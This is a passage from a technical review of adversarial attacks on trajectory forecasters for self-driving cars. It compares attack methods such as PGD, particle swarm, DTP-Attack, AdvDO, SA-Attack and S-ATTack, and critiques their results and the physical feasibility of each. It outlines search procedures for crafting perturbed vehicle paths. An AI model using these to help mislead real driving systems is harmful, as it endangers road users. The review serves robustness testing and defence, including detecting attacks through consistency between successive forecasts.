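4. Use the gradient to update the shifts, and return to step 2, up to 100 times.
5. Keep the shifts that caused the largest error.

Step 2 multiplies the whole perturbation $\Delta$ by the largest factor $\theta$ between 0 and 1 for which the history $H+\theta\Delta$ passes every check. If one position has moved 1.25 metres, $\theta$ is at most 0.8, and all the other shifts also shrink by at least a fifth. The search may miss harmful paths that it would find by correcting only the position that fails a check. With a learning rate of 0.01, the optimiser typically moves each coordinate about a centimetre per step, so a coordinate that starts a metre off in the wrong direction can't reach the opposite limit in 100 steps. This makes it especially important to use several random starts.

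The black-box version replaces the gradient with particle swarm optimisation. It keeps ten candidate perturbations, called particles, and scores each by running the forecaster. Each particle then moves towards a mixture of the best perturbation it has found and the best that any particle has found, with some momentum from its last move. Over 100 rounds, the attack runs the forecaster about 1,000 times.

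On ApolloScape, this did nearly as much damage as PGD. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small search space, which the limits shrink further. Six past positions are 12 numbers, compared with 256 in a single UniAD agent feature. In a simple weighted sum, noise aligned with the weights has about 22 times the effect of random noise with 256 numbers but only about 5 times with 12, so knowing the gradient is less of an advantage. The white-box perturbations were smaller overall, because following the gradient avoids shifts that contribute nothing.

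### How much a single forecast changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested three forecasters from 2019 and 2020 on 100 random scenes from each dataset. On average, the white-box attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. The table shows ADE in metres before and after the attack:

| Forecaster | ApolloScape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
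| Trajectron++, no map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++, with map | | | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The increases range from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to 443% for Trajectron++ on ApolloScape, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. A high percentage can also reflect a low starting error, whereas GRIP++ was more than 7 metres off on NGSIM without an attack. The tight motion limits on that dataset seem to have protected it in some directions. An attack meant to push its forecast to the right raised the rightward error only from 0.18 to 0.31 metres.

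Across all the tests, the directional attacks moved the forecast by an average of 2.0 metres sideways and 3.8 metres along the lane. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count 62.2% of attacks as likely to affect driving because each caused an average deviation of more than 1.85 metres, half a lane's width. Those deviations appear to include errors along the lane, where half a lane's width is not a meaningful threshold, since a car at 10 metres per second covers that distance in under 0.2 seconds. The share of attacks that could fake a lane change may therefore be well below 62.2%.

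When the attack could shift each position by at most 0.2 metres on ApolloScape, it still raised FDE by 80%, and 27% of deviations exceeded half a lane, compared with 53.6% at the 1-metre limit. The share of these large deviations fell only by about half, probably because the limits on speed and acceleration already prevent the attack from using the full metre at most positions.

Small perturbations are harder for ordinary tracking to distinguish from noise, but they are also harder for an attacker to reproduce by driving. Lou and colleagues object that a driver can hardly follow a computed path precisely. An attacker who strays 0.2 metres from the intended path could lose most of a 0.2-metre perturbation. Driving skill doesn't affect the result as a measure of how a forecaster handles small tracking errors.

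When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed half or all of the other agents from the ApolloScape scenes, the error under attack stayed about the same. In scenes where the target accelerated or braked by more than 1 metre per second squared on average, errors were 31% higher without the attack and 20% higher with it. Many of these scenes involved turns at junctions or stops at stop lines, which the forecasters predicted badly even without an attack.

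### Whether a map or better accuracy helps

On nuScenes, Trajectron++ had lower errors under attack when it also received a map. Zhang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the map makes the model rely less on the perturbed positions, so its forecast is less sensitive to them. They report that the map reduced ADE by 22% on normal paths and 31% on perturbed ones. But in their detailed results, ADE fell by 49% on normal paths (from 5.31 to 2.69 metres) and by 22% on perturbed ones (from 8.73 to 6.81). The 31% matches the fall in FDE under attack.

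The attack added 4.1 metres to the error with the map and 3.4 metres without it, which weakens their explanation. The map made forecasts more accurate both with and without the attack, but this test doesn't show that it made them less sensitive to the perturbation.

Better accuracy on normal paths doesn't guarantee robustness either. Trajectron++ without a map was the most accurate forecaster on ApolloScape and NGSIM, but FQA had lower errors on both under attack. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues, FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changing the earlier ones has little effect. Trajectron++ also uses quantities such as speed and acceleration, which a change at any position can affect. The table of simple rules suggests a further reason, which is that using acceleration can help a forecaster predict braking but can also make the same 0.2-metre shift move its forecast several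 times as far. Nobody appears to have checked this by retraining Trajectron++ without acceleration.

Trajectron++ did resist attacks prepared on other models. To measure transfer, Zhang, Hu and colleagues divided the error that a perturbation caused in a new forecaster by the error it caused in the one it was made for, and averaged this over the six goals:

| Forecaster tested | Perturbation made for FQA | Perturbation made for GRIP++ | Perturbation made for Trajectron++ |
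|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

About 90% of the transferred perturbations increased the new forecaster's error. However, the scores include errors the forecaster makes without any attack. Trajectron++ would score roughly 7% on unperturbed paths, so the 15.5% and 16.5% represent a weak effect. An attacker who doesn't know which forecaster the ego vehicle uses may do much less damage than the white-box results suggest.

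### An attack that needs only yes or no

An attacker using particle swarm optimisation needs to know the size of the forecast error after every attempt. With DTP-Attack, which Li, Yan and colleagues published in March 2026, the attacker only needs to know whether the error has passed a threshold. For example, the threshold is an average of 2 metres to the chosen side for a fake lane change, and 3 metres along the lane for fake braking or acceleration.

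The attack also reverses the usual problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues fix the largest allowed change and look for the largest error. Li, Yan and colleagues fix the error and look for the smallest change that causes it:

1. Try random paths near the original until one gets a "yes".
2. Move this path straight towards the original, stopping before the answer becomes "no". The path is now close to the boundary between harmful and harmless paths.
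3. Take a random step at right angles to the line between the two paths. If the answer is "no", shorten the step by 5% and try again.
4. Take a step towards the original. If the answer is "no", shorten this step by 10% and try again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the steps towards the original become negligible, or for at most 1,000 rounds.

The step at right angles hardly changes the distance to the original path. If the perturbation has a total length of 2.00 metres, a sideways step of 0.2 metres increases it to 2.01 metres. A step of 0.1 metres towards the original path then reduces it to 1.91 metres. The sideways steps let the search move along the boundary to places where the boundary is closer to the original path.

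The attack makes most of its reduction in the size of the path change during the early queries. In one ApolloScape scene, the measured size fell from 9.48 to 1.20 in 24 queries, but reaching 0.29 took 2,007 queries, about twice the number Li, Yan and colleagues allowed when they compared attacks.

In the table, success means that the attack faked the intended manoeuvre with a path that also satisfies a model of vehicle motion. The last two columns come from separate attacks on ADE:

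| Forecaster and data | Success | ADE before → after (m) | ADE threshold (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 81% | 4.34 → 8.27 | 7.5 |
| GRIP++, ApolloScape | 76% | 1.66 → 4.68 | 3.5 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 78% | 3.84 → 8.15 | 7.5 |
| Trajectron++, ApolloScape | 80% | 1.00 → 4.23 | 3.5 |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 41% | 1.99 → 4.05 | 7.5 |

Li, Yan and colleagues report that the attack multiplies average displacement error (ADE) by 1.9 to 4.2. These factors depend mostly on the success thresholds they chose. Trajectron++ had an error of 1.00 metre on ApolloScape, so any successful attack with a threshold of 3.5 metres had to multiply it by at least 3.5. A higher threshold would have produced a higher factor and a larger change to the path. The success rate and the size of that change are more informative than these factors.

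The map seems to give real protection against this attack. With a map, success fell from 78% to 41%, and the average change to the path was nearly four times as large. The average ADE also stayed far below its threshold, so many of those attempts probably failed. With the map, 5.9% of the attacked forecasts left the road, compared with 12.9% without it. A planner that has a map could at least recognise such forecasts as suspicious.

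The search ignores the limits of vehicle motion until the final check. Li, Yan and colleagues argue that a path close to a real one will be realistic anyway. Between 19% and 59% of attempts failed, but the results don't separate attempts that missed the threshold from those that produced a path no car could drive.

Another driver would struggle to carry out this attack, because the "yes" or "no" depends on the predicted path, which other drivers can't see. The search also needs hundreds of answers about exactly the same scene, which never recurs on a real road. An attacker could run the search on a copy of the forecaster, but would then have the complete forecasts and could use particle swarm optimisation just as easily.

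The method may be more useful to testers, who can replay one scene many times in a simulator and check whether the ego vehicle brakes harder than a chosen limit. The search would then find the smallest change in the neighbour's path that causes such braking, even without access to the driving system's forecasts.

### Searching among plausible manoeuvres

Moving individual positions in an agent's observed path often makes the path look odd. *AdvDO* (2022) and *SA-Attack* (2024) try to make the altered path drivable. *EL-Attack*, by Bai, Tian and colleagues (CVPR workshop, 2025), instead changes a compressed description of the path.

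One attack uses a trained autoencoder, a network that compresses a path into a few numbers (its latent vector) and reconstructs a path from them. One number describes the time gap to other traffic, three describe whether the car goes straight, left or right, and the rest cover everything else. The attack adds noise to these numbers and turns them back into a path. Changing the time-gap number affects the whole path, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) might shift a single point. A second network, the discriminator, pushes the latent numbers towards their expected distributions to keep the reconstructed paths realistic.

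Bai and colleagues also train the network to pull the neighbour's forecast towards a chosen point on the centreline ahead of the ego vehicle, a more specific goal than "left" or "right". They give more weight to the near future. This target suits a test of the whole driving system, because a forecast error matters most if it puts the neighbour in the ego vehicle's way.

Researchers ran 250 tests on forecasters trained on Argoverse, a public forecasting dataset. The forecasters included VectorNet and TNT, both from around 2020, and Traj-LLM, a 2024 model by some of the same researchers that includes a pretrained language model.

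| Attack | Success on VectorNet | Success on TNT | Success on Traj-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | 49.6% | 11.6% | |
| AdvDO | 47.2% | 15.6% | |
| SA-Attack | 85.2% | 72.4% | |
| EL-Attack | 89.2% | 87.6% | 41.6% |

EL-Attack's lead of 4 percentage points over SA-Attack on VectorNet amounts to only ten scenes out of 250, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 15 points on TNT is more convincing, especially as Bai and colleagues used VectorNet to train the attack.

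Bai and colleagues have weaker evidence that the paths are realistic. They compared one crafted path with 1,000 ordinary ones using dynamic time warping, a distance measure that allows for differences in timing. Only 0.1% of the ordinary paths fell in the closest group. They take this to mean the path is plausible, but it could equally mean the path is unusual. They also tested how a real car running the Autoware driving software with TNT reacted to simulated attackers. On a straight road, the forecast resembled a U-turn and the car made an emergency stop. They describe four such scenarios but give no failure rates.

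### Newer forecasters

Most of these attacks still use forecasters that are several years old. Even DTP-Attack, from 2026, used only Trajectron++ and GRIP++. The lower success rate on Traj-LLM suggests that newer designs may be harder to mislead, although EL-Attack still raised its ADE from 1.88 to 3.11 metres. But AgentFormer, which is newer than Trajectron++, did worse in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), where its ADE rose from 1.86 to 5.09 with a limit of 0.5.

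Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, attacked three newer forecasters on recordings of German roundabouts. Their attack changes a car's control actions and keeps each position within a set distance of the original. The table gives the average error of the best of six forecasts, in metres, for models trained on the same roundabout data and attacked with perturbations made for them:

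| Forecaster | No attack | Limit 0.25 m | Limit 0.5 m | Limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.32 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.47 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.16 | 10.23 |

Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues conclude that AutoBot and Wayformer are highly vulnerable, even to attacks made for a different model. There is reason to doubt this, because the two models' errors barely change with the size limit on the perturbation or with the model it was made for. If the perturbations caused the errors, a limit four times as large should increase them, as it does for ADAPT. The error of a fourth forecaster, FJMP, also rose by about the same amount at every limit, from 2.0 to about 12.6 metres, on perturbations made for the other three.

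More likely, something in how the attack rebuilds the paths makes these models' predictions worse. The attack also smooths each path, for example, which may be why ADAPT's error sometimes fell slightly on perturbations made for other models. The experiments lack a simple control, which is to run the original paths through the same processing with no perturbation. If Wayformer's error still rose to 10 metres, the perturbation would not be the cause.

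ADAPT's 34% increase is therefore the most credible result. It is modest, but a best-of-six score doesn't measure whether the attack changed which forecast was most probable.

### Pedestrians

Limits on motion can reject many perturbed paths for cars, which can't suddenly move sideways, but not for pedestrians, who can stop or turn within a step. Suppose a pedestrian is standing a metre from the kerb, and an attack moves the last recorded position 0.2 metres towards the road. If positions are recorded every half second, this creates a false speed of 0.4 metres per second, which is slower than a normal walk, so no reasonable limit would exclude it. But a forecaster that assumes this speed will continue puts the pedestrian 0.4 metres into the road after three seconds.

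Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, attacked six models that forecast pedestrians' paths. Their attack, S-ATTack, shifts each of one person's past positions by up to 0.2 metres, until the forecasts for that person and another come within 0.2 metres of each other. They capped the shifts at 0.2 metres because methods that locate people from images are typically wrong by more than that.

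| Forecaster | Predicted collisions, no attack | Under attack | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LSTM | 7.8% | 89.8% | 3.1 cm |
| S-Att | 9.4% | 86.4% | 5.7 cm |
| S-GAN | 13.9% | 85.0% | 3.4 cm |
| D-Pool | 7.3% | 88.0% | 4.2 cm |
| S-STGCNN | 16.3% | 59.1% | 11 cm |
| PECNet | 15.0% | 64.9% | 7.1 cm |

Random noise with an average shift of 20 centimetres produced collisions in only 17.6% of D-Pool's forecasts, although the shifts were nearly five times as large as S-ATTack's. The collision rate also depended on the attack's target. It was 44.7% when the attack tried to bring the person closer to everyone at every moment, 84.8% when it aimed at the nearest person and moment, and 88.0% when the target was chosen during the search.

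A small change is enough to make the forecasts of two people already walking close together touch, so these rates don't mean that the forecasts moved by metres. A predicted collision between two pedestrians also may not affect a car. For a driving test, a better goal would be to move the pedestrian's forecast into the ego vehicle's path.

When Saadatnejad and colleagues added random noise to one position at a time, noise in the most recent position again affected the forecast most. S-ATTack also concentrated its changes near the end of the history.

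Perturbations made for one of four learned forecasters also worked on the others, causing collisions in 41% to 88% of cases. A forecaster with a built-in rule that people avoid each other had collisions in at most 1.3% of cases, but it is less accurate on normal data. In *TrajRS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) have since worked on pedestrian forecasters whose robustness they can certify mathematically.

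### Changing the forecast for a different agent

Forecasting models process agents together, so an attacker might change the forecast for a vehicle near the ego vehicle without altering that vehicle's own track. The attacker could use a third car instead, perhaps one that the ego vehicle would otherwise ignore.

S-ATTack shows that forecasts affect each other. When Saadatnejad and colleagues kept the other pedestrians' forecasts fixed during the search, the attack failed in a case where it had previously worked, because the others' forecasts moved out of the way once the forecaster ran normally. In another example, they shifted only a third pedestrian's past positions, and the forecasts for two other people collided. That second example is a single hand-picked scene, and they left further study of such attacks to future work.

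For cars, most of the available evidence comes from removing agents. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five people per scene mark every agent that could influence the ego vehicle's driver. On average, they marked 13% of the agents. The researchers then deleted all the others and forecast the ego vehicle's path again. A good forecast should hardly change, but minADE changed by 25% to 38% of its original value, depending on the model. The change was small in most scenes but reached several metres in a few.

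These percentages include forecasts that improved as well as those that got worse. The average error of MultiPath++, one of the models, rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, and its forecasts improved in 43% of scenes. Deleting most of the traffic also creates unusually empty scenes. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant agents as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. An attacker who can alter one car's path has much less influence than these deletions suggest.

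*Super Agents and Confounders* repeated the deletion test on two newer forecasters, MTR and EDA, whose minADE changed by 13% and 17%. Random noise on the input tracks changed the error of two other forecasters by only about 1% to 2%, but the comparison is rough because those forecasters were tested on a different dataset. The pedestrian results also show that random noise is a poor guide to the worst case.

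The researchers trained one of the forecasters, QEANet, five times on the same data. The neighbours that improved the forecast differed between the copies nearly as much as if they had been picked at random, so an attack through a third car might fail on a retrained copy. A tester can check for this weakness by shifting the third car's past positions by up to 0.2 metres to increase the neighbour's directional error. Comparing the result with random shifts of the same size shows how much of the effect is adversarial, and repeating the test on several retrained copies shows whether the effect comes from the design or from one training run.

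## Keeping a perturbed track consistent over time

Most of the attacks described so far alter one observed history to spoil one forecast. On the road, the neighbouring car keeps moving, and the forecaster makes a new forecast from each new position. An attacker who misleads the ego vehicle by driving therefore has to meet three requirements:

- **Drivable history:** a real car could follow the altered positions at the recorded times.
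- **Lasting error:** successive forecasts from overlapping histories all stay wrong.
- **Reachable future:** from the end of the altered history, the car can still drive the path that the test uses as the right answer.

Papers often call an attack realistic when it meets only one of these conditions. An intruder who corrupts the track inside the ego vehicle's software has an easier task, because the perturbed history needs to be drivable only if some module checks it, and the recorded future is still the correct ground truth.

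### Drivable histories

A tester can estimate acceleration from three successive positions, $\Delta t$ seconds apart:

$$a_t=\frac{p_{t+1}-2p_t+p_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Suppose the neighbour drives at a steady speed and an attack moves one position in the middle of its history by $\delta = 0.2$ metres. The acceleration at that point changes by $2\delta/\Delta t^2$. At two positions per second, this is 1.6 metres per second squared, about that of gentle braking. At ten positions per second, it is 40 metres per second squared, roughly four times the deceleration of an emergency stop.

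A perturbation budget in metres that is reasonable at one sampling rate can be impossible at another. Li and colleagues argue that a path close to a real one will be realistic, but this argument would be much weaker at ten positions per second than at the two per second in their data.

Among the dataset-based limits of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, the limit on how quickly acceleration changes is often the strictest. In the example with two positions per second, acceleration goes from +0.8 to −1.6 within half a second, a rate of 4.8 metres per second cubed. The limit along the lane is 16.8 for ApolloScape and 3.9 for nuScenes. The sideways limits are 3.2 and 1.1, so a sideways shift of this size fails on both datasets. An attack can still move a position further if it moves the neighbouring positions too.

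These limits leave out curvature, which is one divided by the turning radius. A car with speed $v$ on a path of curvature $\kappa$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2\kappa$. The nuScenes limit of 0.94 metres per second squared permits a turning radius as small as 107 metres at 10 metres per second, but at 1 metre per second it permits 1.1 metres, and cars typically need about 5. This probably explains why *AdvDO* found that 9% to 14% of the paths from this attack broke its curvature limit.

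*AdvDO* also objects that nuScenes contains accelerations above 20 metres per second squared, which no ordinary car can reach. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues exclude such outliers, and their acceleration limit for nuScenes is 2.6 metres per second squared.

### Changing the controls instead of the positions

*AdvDO* changes the driver's controls and computes the positions from them. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, which replaces the two wheels on each axle with one:

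$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\\ \theta\\ v\end{pmatrix}_{t+1}=\begin{pmatrix}x\\ y\\ \theta\\ v\end{pmatrix}_{t}+\Delta t\begin{pmatrix}v\cos\theta\\ v\sin\theta\\ v\kappa\\ a\end{pmatrix}_{t}.$$

The state consists of the position $(x,y)$, the heading $\theta$ and the speed $v$. The attacker chooses the controls, which are the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$. Solving the equations in reverse recovers the controls from a recorded path, but positions half a second apart are too sparse for this to be accurate, so *AdvDO* first builds a denser path through them. PGD then changes the controls, with penalties for straying more than about 1 metre from the original path, getting close to other agents or exceeding the vehicle's limits.

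The effect of a changed control builds up over time. If the neighbour brakes by an extra 0.4 metres per second squared for one second, it ends up 0.2 metres behind where it would otherwise have been and 0.4 metres per second slower. The forecaster then extrapolates from a speed change that a real car could produce.

The bicycle model ignores tyre grip, so a real car may not be able to follow its paths. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) adopt *AdvDO*'s limit of 0.05 per metre on changes in curvature. In a turn, a change of that size can add 1.25 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration at 5 metres per second and about 11 at 15 metres per second, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide.

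*AdvDO* compares its attack with the position search by Zhang, Hu and colleagues on 150 nuScenes scenes. The table gives ADE in metres:

| Forecaster | No attack | Position search | Position search with vehicle limits | *AdvDO*, current state fixed | *AdvDO*, starting state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
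| Trajectron++, with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

With realistic vehicle limits, the position search had almost no effect, but *AdvDO* found paths with no curvature violations that added 1.3 to 1.6 metres to the error. One likely reason the position search missed these paths is that it shrinks all the shifts together whenever a single position breaks a limit. A tester who ran only the position search might therefore wrongly conclude that the forecasters were robust to any path a car can drive.

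The paths also looked fairly normal to people. Five licensed drivers each judged 50 of them and, on average, thought 2.2 of the 50 broke traffic rules.

### Letting a simulated driver smooth the path

*SA-Attack* first looks for harmful positions with PGD, starting from 20 random perturbations and limiting only the distance from the original positions. It then joins these positions to the real states before and after them, and a path-following model drives along the result. This model, called pure pursuit, repeatedly steers towards a point further along the path. The distance to that point is $2v$, or what the car covers in two seconds. If the point is $\vartheta$ metres to the side of the car's heading, the model aims for a curvature of

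$$c=\frac{2\vartheta}{(2v)^2}.$$

The sideways acceleration $v^2c$ then equals $\vartheta/2$ at any speed, so a point 1 metre to the side always requires 0.5 metres per second squared. The attack therefore doesn't need separate limits for slow and fast traffic. It also caps how quickly the curvature can change.

Acceleration stayed below 1.8 m/s² in every scene, whereas about 10% of the paths from the position search exceeded 6 m/s². *SA-Attack* still raised Trajectron++'s ADE on ApolloScape from 1.00 to 4.28 metres, and GRIP++'s from 1.66 to 3.93 metres.

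Some of this effect may come from the rebuilding rather than the harmful positions. *SA-Attack* uses one average speed per scene and samples the finished path at equal intervals, which seems likely to erase any real braking. If a car brakes at 2 metres per second squared for three seconds, spacing its positions evenly moves the middle one by 2.25 metres, and the forecaster's input no longer shows the car slowing down. Rebuilding the unperturbed path the same way would show how much of the error comes from the rebuilding alone.

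*Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) presents paths meant to look like human driving. It describes motion in Frenet coordinates, which give a car's distance along a reference line and its sideways distance from that line. The attack succeeded more than 87% of the time on two forecasters and two datasets.

### Errors that last for several forecasts

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also attacked several forecasts in a row. On ApolloScape, where each forecast uses a history of six positions, six successive forecasts over three seconds draw on only 11 altered positions in total, whereas six separate attacks could choose 36 shifts. The same position can be the latest in one forecast and the second latest in the next, so a shift that harms one forecast may undo the harm to another.

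The rule that extends the latest speed shows how this works. Let $d_t$ be the shift of the position at time $t$, counted as positive if it is forwards. The error of a forecast $T$ seconds ahead is

$$e_t=d_t+\frac{T}{\Delta t}\,(d_t-d_{t-1}).$$

When averaged over $n$ forecasts in a row, all the differences cancel except the first and last shifts:

$$\bar e=\bar d+\frac{T}{n\,\Delta t}\,(d_n-d_0).$$

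With two positions per second and shifts of up to 0.2 metres, the error of one three-second forecast can reach 2.6 metres. The average forward error over six forecasts can't exceed 0.6 metres. The table compares three ways to use the same budget. A jump is the distance between two successive forecasts for the same future moment, measured at the end of the older forecast:

| Shifts over six forecasts | Average error in either direction (m) | Average forward error (m) | Largest jump (m) | Peak acceleration (m/s²) |
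|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating back and forth | 2.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| One sudden step forwards | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Steady drift forwards | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Average displacement error (ADE) ignores direction, so an attack can keep it high by making the forecast alternately too long and too short. This doesn't work for an attacker who wants the ego vehicle to predict one particular manoeuvre.

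The experiments fit this pattern. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked three seconds of forecasts on ApolloScape instead of a single one, the increase in ADE fell from 239% to 142%, and the increase in FDE from 206% to 127%. Errors in a chosen direction fell much more. The average deviation fell from 2.49 to 0.95 metres sideways and from 6.31 to 1.55 metres along the lane. The 6.31 figure may be too high, since their detailed results for the three forecasters average about 4.5 metres. The share of deviations above half a lane's width fell from 53.6% to 22%.

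For a test of the whole driving system, the directional figures are more useful than the 142%. A planner that gets a new forecast every half-second may partly average out errors that keep changing direction, but a smaller error that always points the same way can still mislead it. In one of their examples, a neighbouring vehicle actually moves into the ego vehicle's lane. The attack raised the average deviation away from that lane only from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, yet the forecasts showed the lane change 2.5 seconds later than they would have without it. The lidar attack by Yu and colleagues also aimed for a lasting error instead of searching for one bad moment.

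### Futures the agent can still reach

One version of *AdvDO* fixes the car's position, heading and speed at their correct values at the moment of the forecast, so the car can still drive the recorded future exactly. This version raised ADE by 15% to 32%, compared with 70% to 85% when the attack fixed only the starting state. Between a fifth and a half of the added error therefore remained when the car was certain to be able to follow the recorded future. This is probably a low estimate, because a real attacker could end up slightly off the original path and rejoin it.

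Fixing the current state doesn't work for successive forecasts, because every position in turn becomes the current one and the attacker would have nothing left to change. To cause a lasting error, the perturbed track has to depart somewhat from the original path, which makes the recorded future harder to reach.

Schumann and colleagues therefore alter the future as well as the history. They use L-GAP, a set of 1,024 left turns that 16 people drove in a simulator. The turning car is the attacker, and the ego vehicle approaches from the opposite direction. Trajectron++ takes 12 past positions, a tenth of a second apart, as input and forecasts the next 1.2 seconds. It makes this forecast at about the last moment when the ego vehicle could still stop before the junction. They trained the model on both L-GAP and nuScenes, because the drivers in L-GAP only turn left or wait.

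Their attack can change the acceleration by up to 2 metres per second squared. To keep the altered path near the original, they add a penalty of $-\ln(0.9-d)$ for each position, where $d$ is its distance from the original in metres. The penalty grows without limit as $d$ approaches 0.9. For past positions, $d$ is measured to the original position at the same moment, while for future positions it is measured to the nearest point on the original path. The car can therefore reach points on its future path somewhat early or late.

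The table shows the attacks that aimed to raise ADE, with the same type of distance limit on the history:

| What the attack changes | ADE (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Largest shift in the history (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 | |
| Positions | 4.045 | 53.4 | 0.77 |
| Positions, within dataset limits | 3.073 | 49.4 | 0.71 |
| Controls | 1.030 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Controls, with the future constrained | 0.250 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

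No car can follow the paths that the two position attacks produce. Their acceleration averages about five times that of gravity, and their curvature averages at least 20 per metre, equivalent to a turning radius of 5 centimetres or less. Schumann and colleagues conclude that the typically reported loss of accuracy comes largely from such impossible inputs.

That conclusion is too broad to apply to the earlier results on nuScenes and ApolloScape. L-GAP has ten positions per second, so a shift in position implies 25 times the acceleration that the same shift would at two per second. The limits based on L-GAP were also much looser than those of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, because the dataset includes several collisions with extreme accelerations.

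The drop from 1.030 to 0.250 metres is more relevant to those results. If the turning car reaches its 0.84-metre shift by braking steadily, it ends up about 1.4 metres per second slower than in the recording. With an extra 2 metres per second squared of acceleration, it would need about 2.3 seconds to catch up and match the recorded speed, but the forecast covers only 1.2 seconds. The car can't return to its recorded trajectory in that time, so some of the 1.030-metre error comes from its changed position rather than a mistake by the forecaster. A rule that extends the latest speed would have an average error of about 1.7 metres on the same history, so this result alone doesn't reveal a weakness specific to Trajectron++.

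The 0.250-metre ADE understates the worst case. When Schumann and colleagues aimed the same constrained attack at FDE instead of ADE, ADE rose to 0.581 metres, and the largest shift rose from 0.15 to 0.46 metres. The attack on ADE had evidently stopped well short of what the limits allow. With FDE as the target, constraining the future reduced ADE from 1.059 to 0.581 metres, which removes about half of the added error rather than most of it.

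Their ADE formula also compares the forecast with the original future, even when the attack has altered that future. This matters little when the two paths are close. With a looser limit on the perturbation, the altered future would be the better standard, because the attacker would actually drive it.

Together with the *AdvDO* results, this suggests that the errors from earlier attacks overestimate what another driver could cause, perhaps by a factor of two or more. They remain useful for a corrupted track, where the recorded future is correct. The size of the overestimate will depend on the dataset and the length of the forecast. If a forecaster carries forward a speed error of 0.25 metres per second, its predicted position will be off by 0.3 metres after 1.2 seconds and by 1.5 metres after six seconds.

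### What happened with other roads and forecasters

One junction manoeuvre and one forecaster can't establish how vulnerable forecasters are in general. In the later journal version of the paper, Schumann and colleagues report significant increases in error for two forecasters on several datasets. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, give detailed results for the same kind of attack on L-GAP and on rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts. The table shows ADE in metres without a defence:

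| Forecaster and data | No attack | Limit 0.25 m | Limit 0.5 m | Limit 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |
| ADAPT, left turns | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |

The small effect in the 2025 experiment doesn't occur in every setting. On the roundabouts, perturbations limited to 0.25 metres multiplied Trajectron++'s error by 43 but raised ADAPT's by only 22%. Without an attack, Trajectron++ was the more accurate of the two.

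The roundabout result for Trajectron++ needs checking before anyone uses it as a measure of robustness. Almost all of the increase in error appears at the smallest limit, and a limit four times as large adds only another 27%. AutoBot and Wayformer showed a similar pattern on German roundabouts in *STEP*, and here too the cause may be the way the attack rebuilds the path rather than the perturbation. The left-turn results look more like the effect of a perturbation because the error grows with the limit.

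### Whether the forecasts can reveal the attack

Since a lasting attack has to mislead one forecast after another, the ego vehicle could look for disagreement between them. *Bootstrap Motion Forecasting With Self-Consistent Constraints* (2022) uses this idea in training. It shifts the observed history by a few steps and trains the forecaster to make the two forecasts agree where they overlap. The same comparison could serve as a check while driving. If $p_t(u)$ is the position that the forecast made at time $t$ gives for moment $u$, the average jump is

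$$J_t=\frac{1}{L_O-1}\sum_{k=1}^{L_O-1}\big\lVert p_t(t+k)-p_{t-1}(t+k)\big\rVert .$$

Real drivers change what they are doing, which can also make the forecast jump, so a large jump isn't proof of an attack. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second starts to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the forecast uses two positions per second, the end of a three-second constant-speed forecast moves by 3 metres after the first half-second and by another 6 after the next. Those jumps are larger than the 2.4 and 4.8 metres that the sudden step and the alternating shifts caused in the earlier table. An ordinary tracking error can also make the forecast jump, as in the example with a single false box.

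The direction of the jumps is more informative. Braking moves the forecast backwards several times in a row, whereas the alternating attack moves it back and forth. A steady drift causes only one small jump at the start, and then the forecasts agree perfectly with each other even though they are all wrong. With the constant-speed rule, using a steady drift limits the attacker to an average error of 0.4 metres. A learned forecaster could be easier to exploit if a small drift makes it predict a different manoeuvre and keep predicting it.

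Comparing consecutive forecasts is harder when a forecaster predicts several possible paths, each with a probability. An attack that changes only the probabilities can make a different path the most probable, so the top forecast shifts by metres even though the paths themselves are unchanged. A check should therefore match each path with its counterpart in the previous forecast and track the probabilities separately.

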